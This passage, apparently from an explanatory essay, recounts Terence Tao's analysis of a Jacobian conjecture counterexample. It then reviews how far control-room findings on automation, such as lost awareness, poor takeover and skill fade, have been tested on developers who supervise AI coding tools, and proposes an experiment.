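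The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog What's new that the example looked like a "massive miracle" (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). For the determinant to be constant, all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients had to be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. The calculation confirms that they are zero but doesn't show why.

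Tao rebuilt the example from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic, which is why three points end up in the same place. If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to them leaves it clear which roots belong to which polynomial, so the map can be undone locally.

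One step still puzzled Tao. The construction first produces a curved space, and it disproves the conjecture only if that space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which happens in just one of three kinds of case. He could confirm the equivalence by calculation, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took another approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and explained which terms appear in the polynomials, but not the numbers in front of them.

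This work gave mathematicians ideas they could use elsewhere, for instance on the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Tao wrote. It did not make it any more certain that the conjecture is false. A controller needs to understand a solution for a similar reason, since a pilot may refuse a turn that software has confirmed is safe. But unlike Tao, who had no deadline, she would have to respond at once.

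### Which findings have been tested on developers?

Researchers applied control-room findings to AI coding tools before agents became common. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argued that programmers who review AI-written code lose situation awareness, as operators do. Their evidence was mainly programmers' reports of struggling to understand and debug the code. This is weaker evidence than that from the out-of-the-loop experiments, which measured awareness or takeover directly.

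The support for each finding varies:

| Finding or concern from control rooms | Evidence about developers |
|---|---|
| Checking a tool's work can cost more time than the tool saves | Tested in METR's early 2025 experiment, with tools now out of date |
| People accept wrong proposals | Some support from earlier research on judging AI-written code |
| People lose track when a machine does the work | Developers report it, but the interviews did not measure it |
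| People check less carefully as approvals mount up | Consistent with the 2026 survey, which did not follow anyone over time |
| People take over badly when automation fails | Simkute and colleagues argue largely by analogy |
| Skill fades over months | Mitchell and colleagues infer it from other uses of AI |

Takeover and understanding would be easier to test on developers than on controllers, because a mistake in a copy of a program endangers nobody. Researchers could have one group build a feature by hand and another supervise an agent building it, then take the agent away and ask both groups to repair the same fault. A third group could repair the same fault in a colleague's code, which would show whether any difficulty comes from using the agent or from not having written the code. Repeating the test after six months, with unfamiliar code, would begin to show whether skill fades as well.
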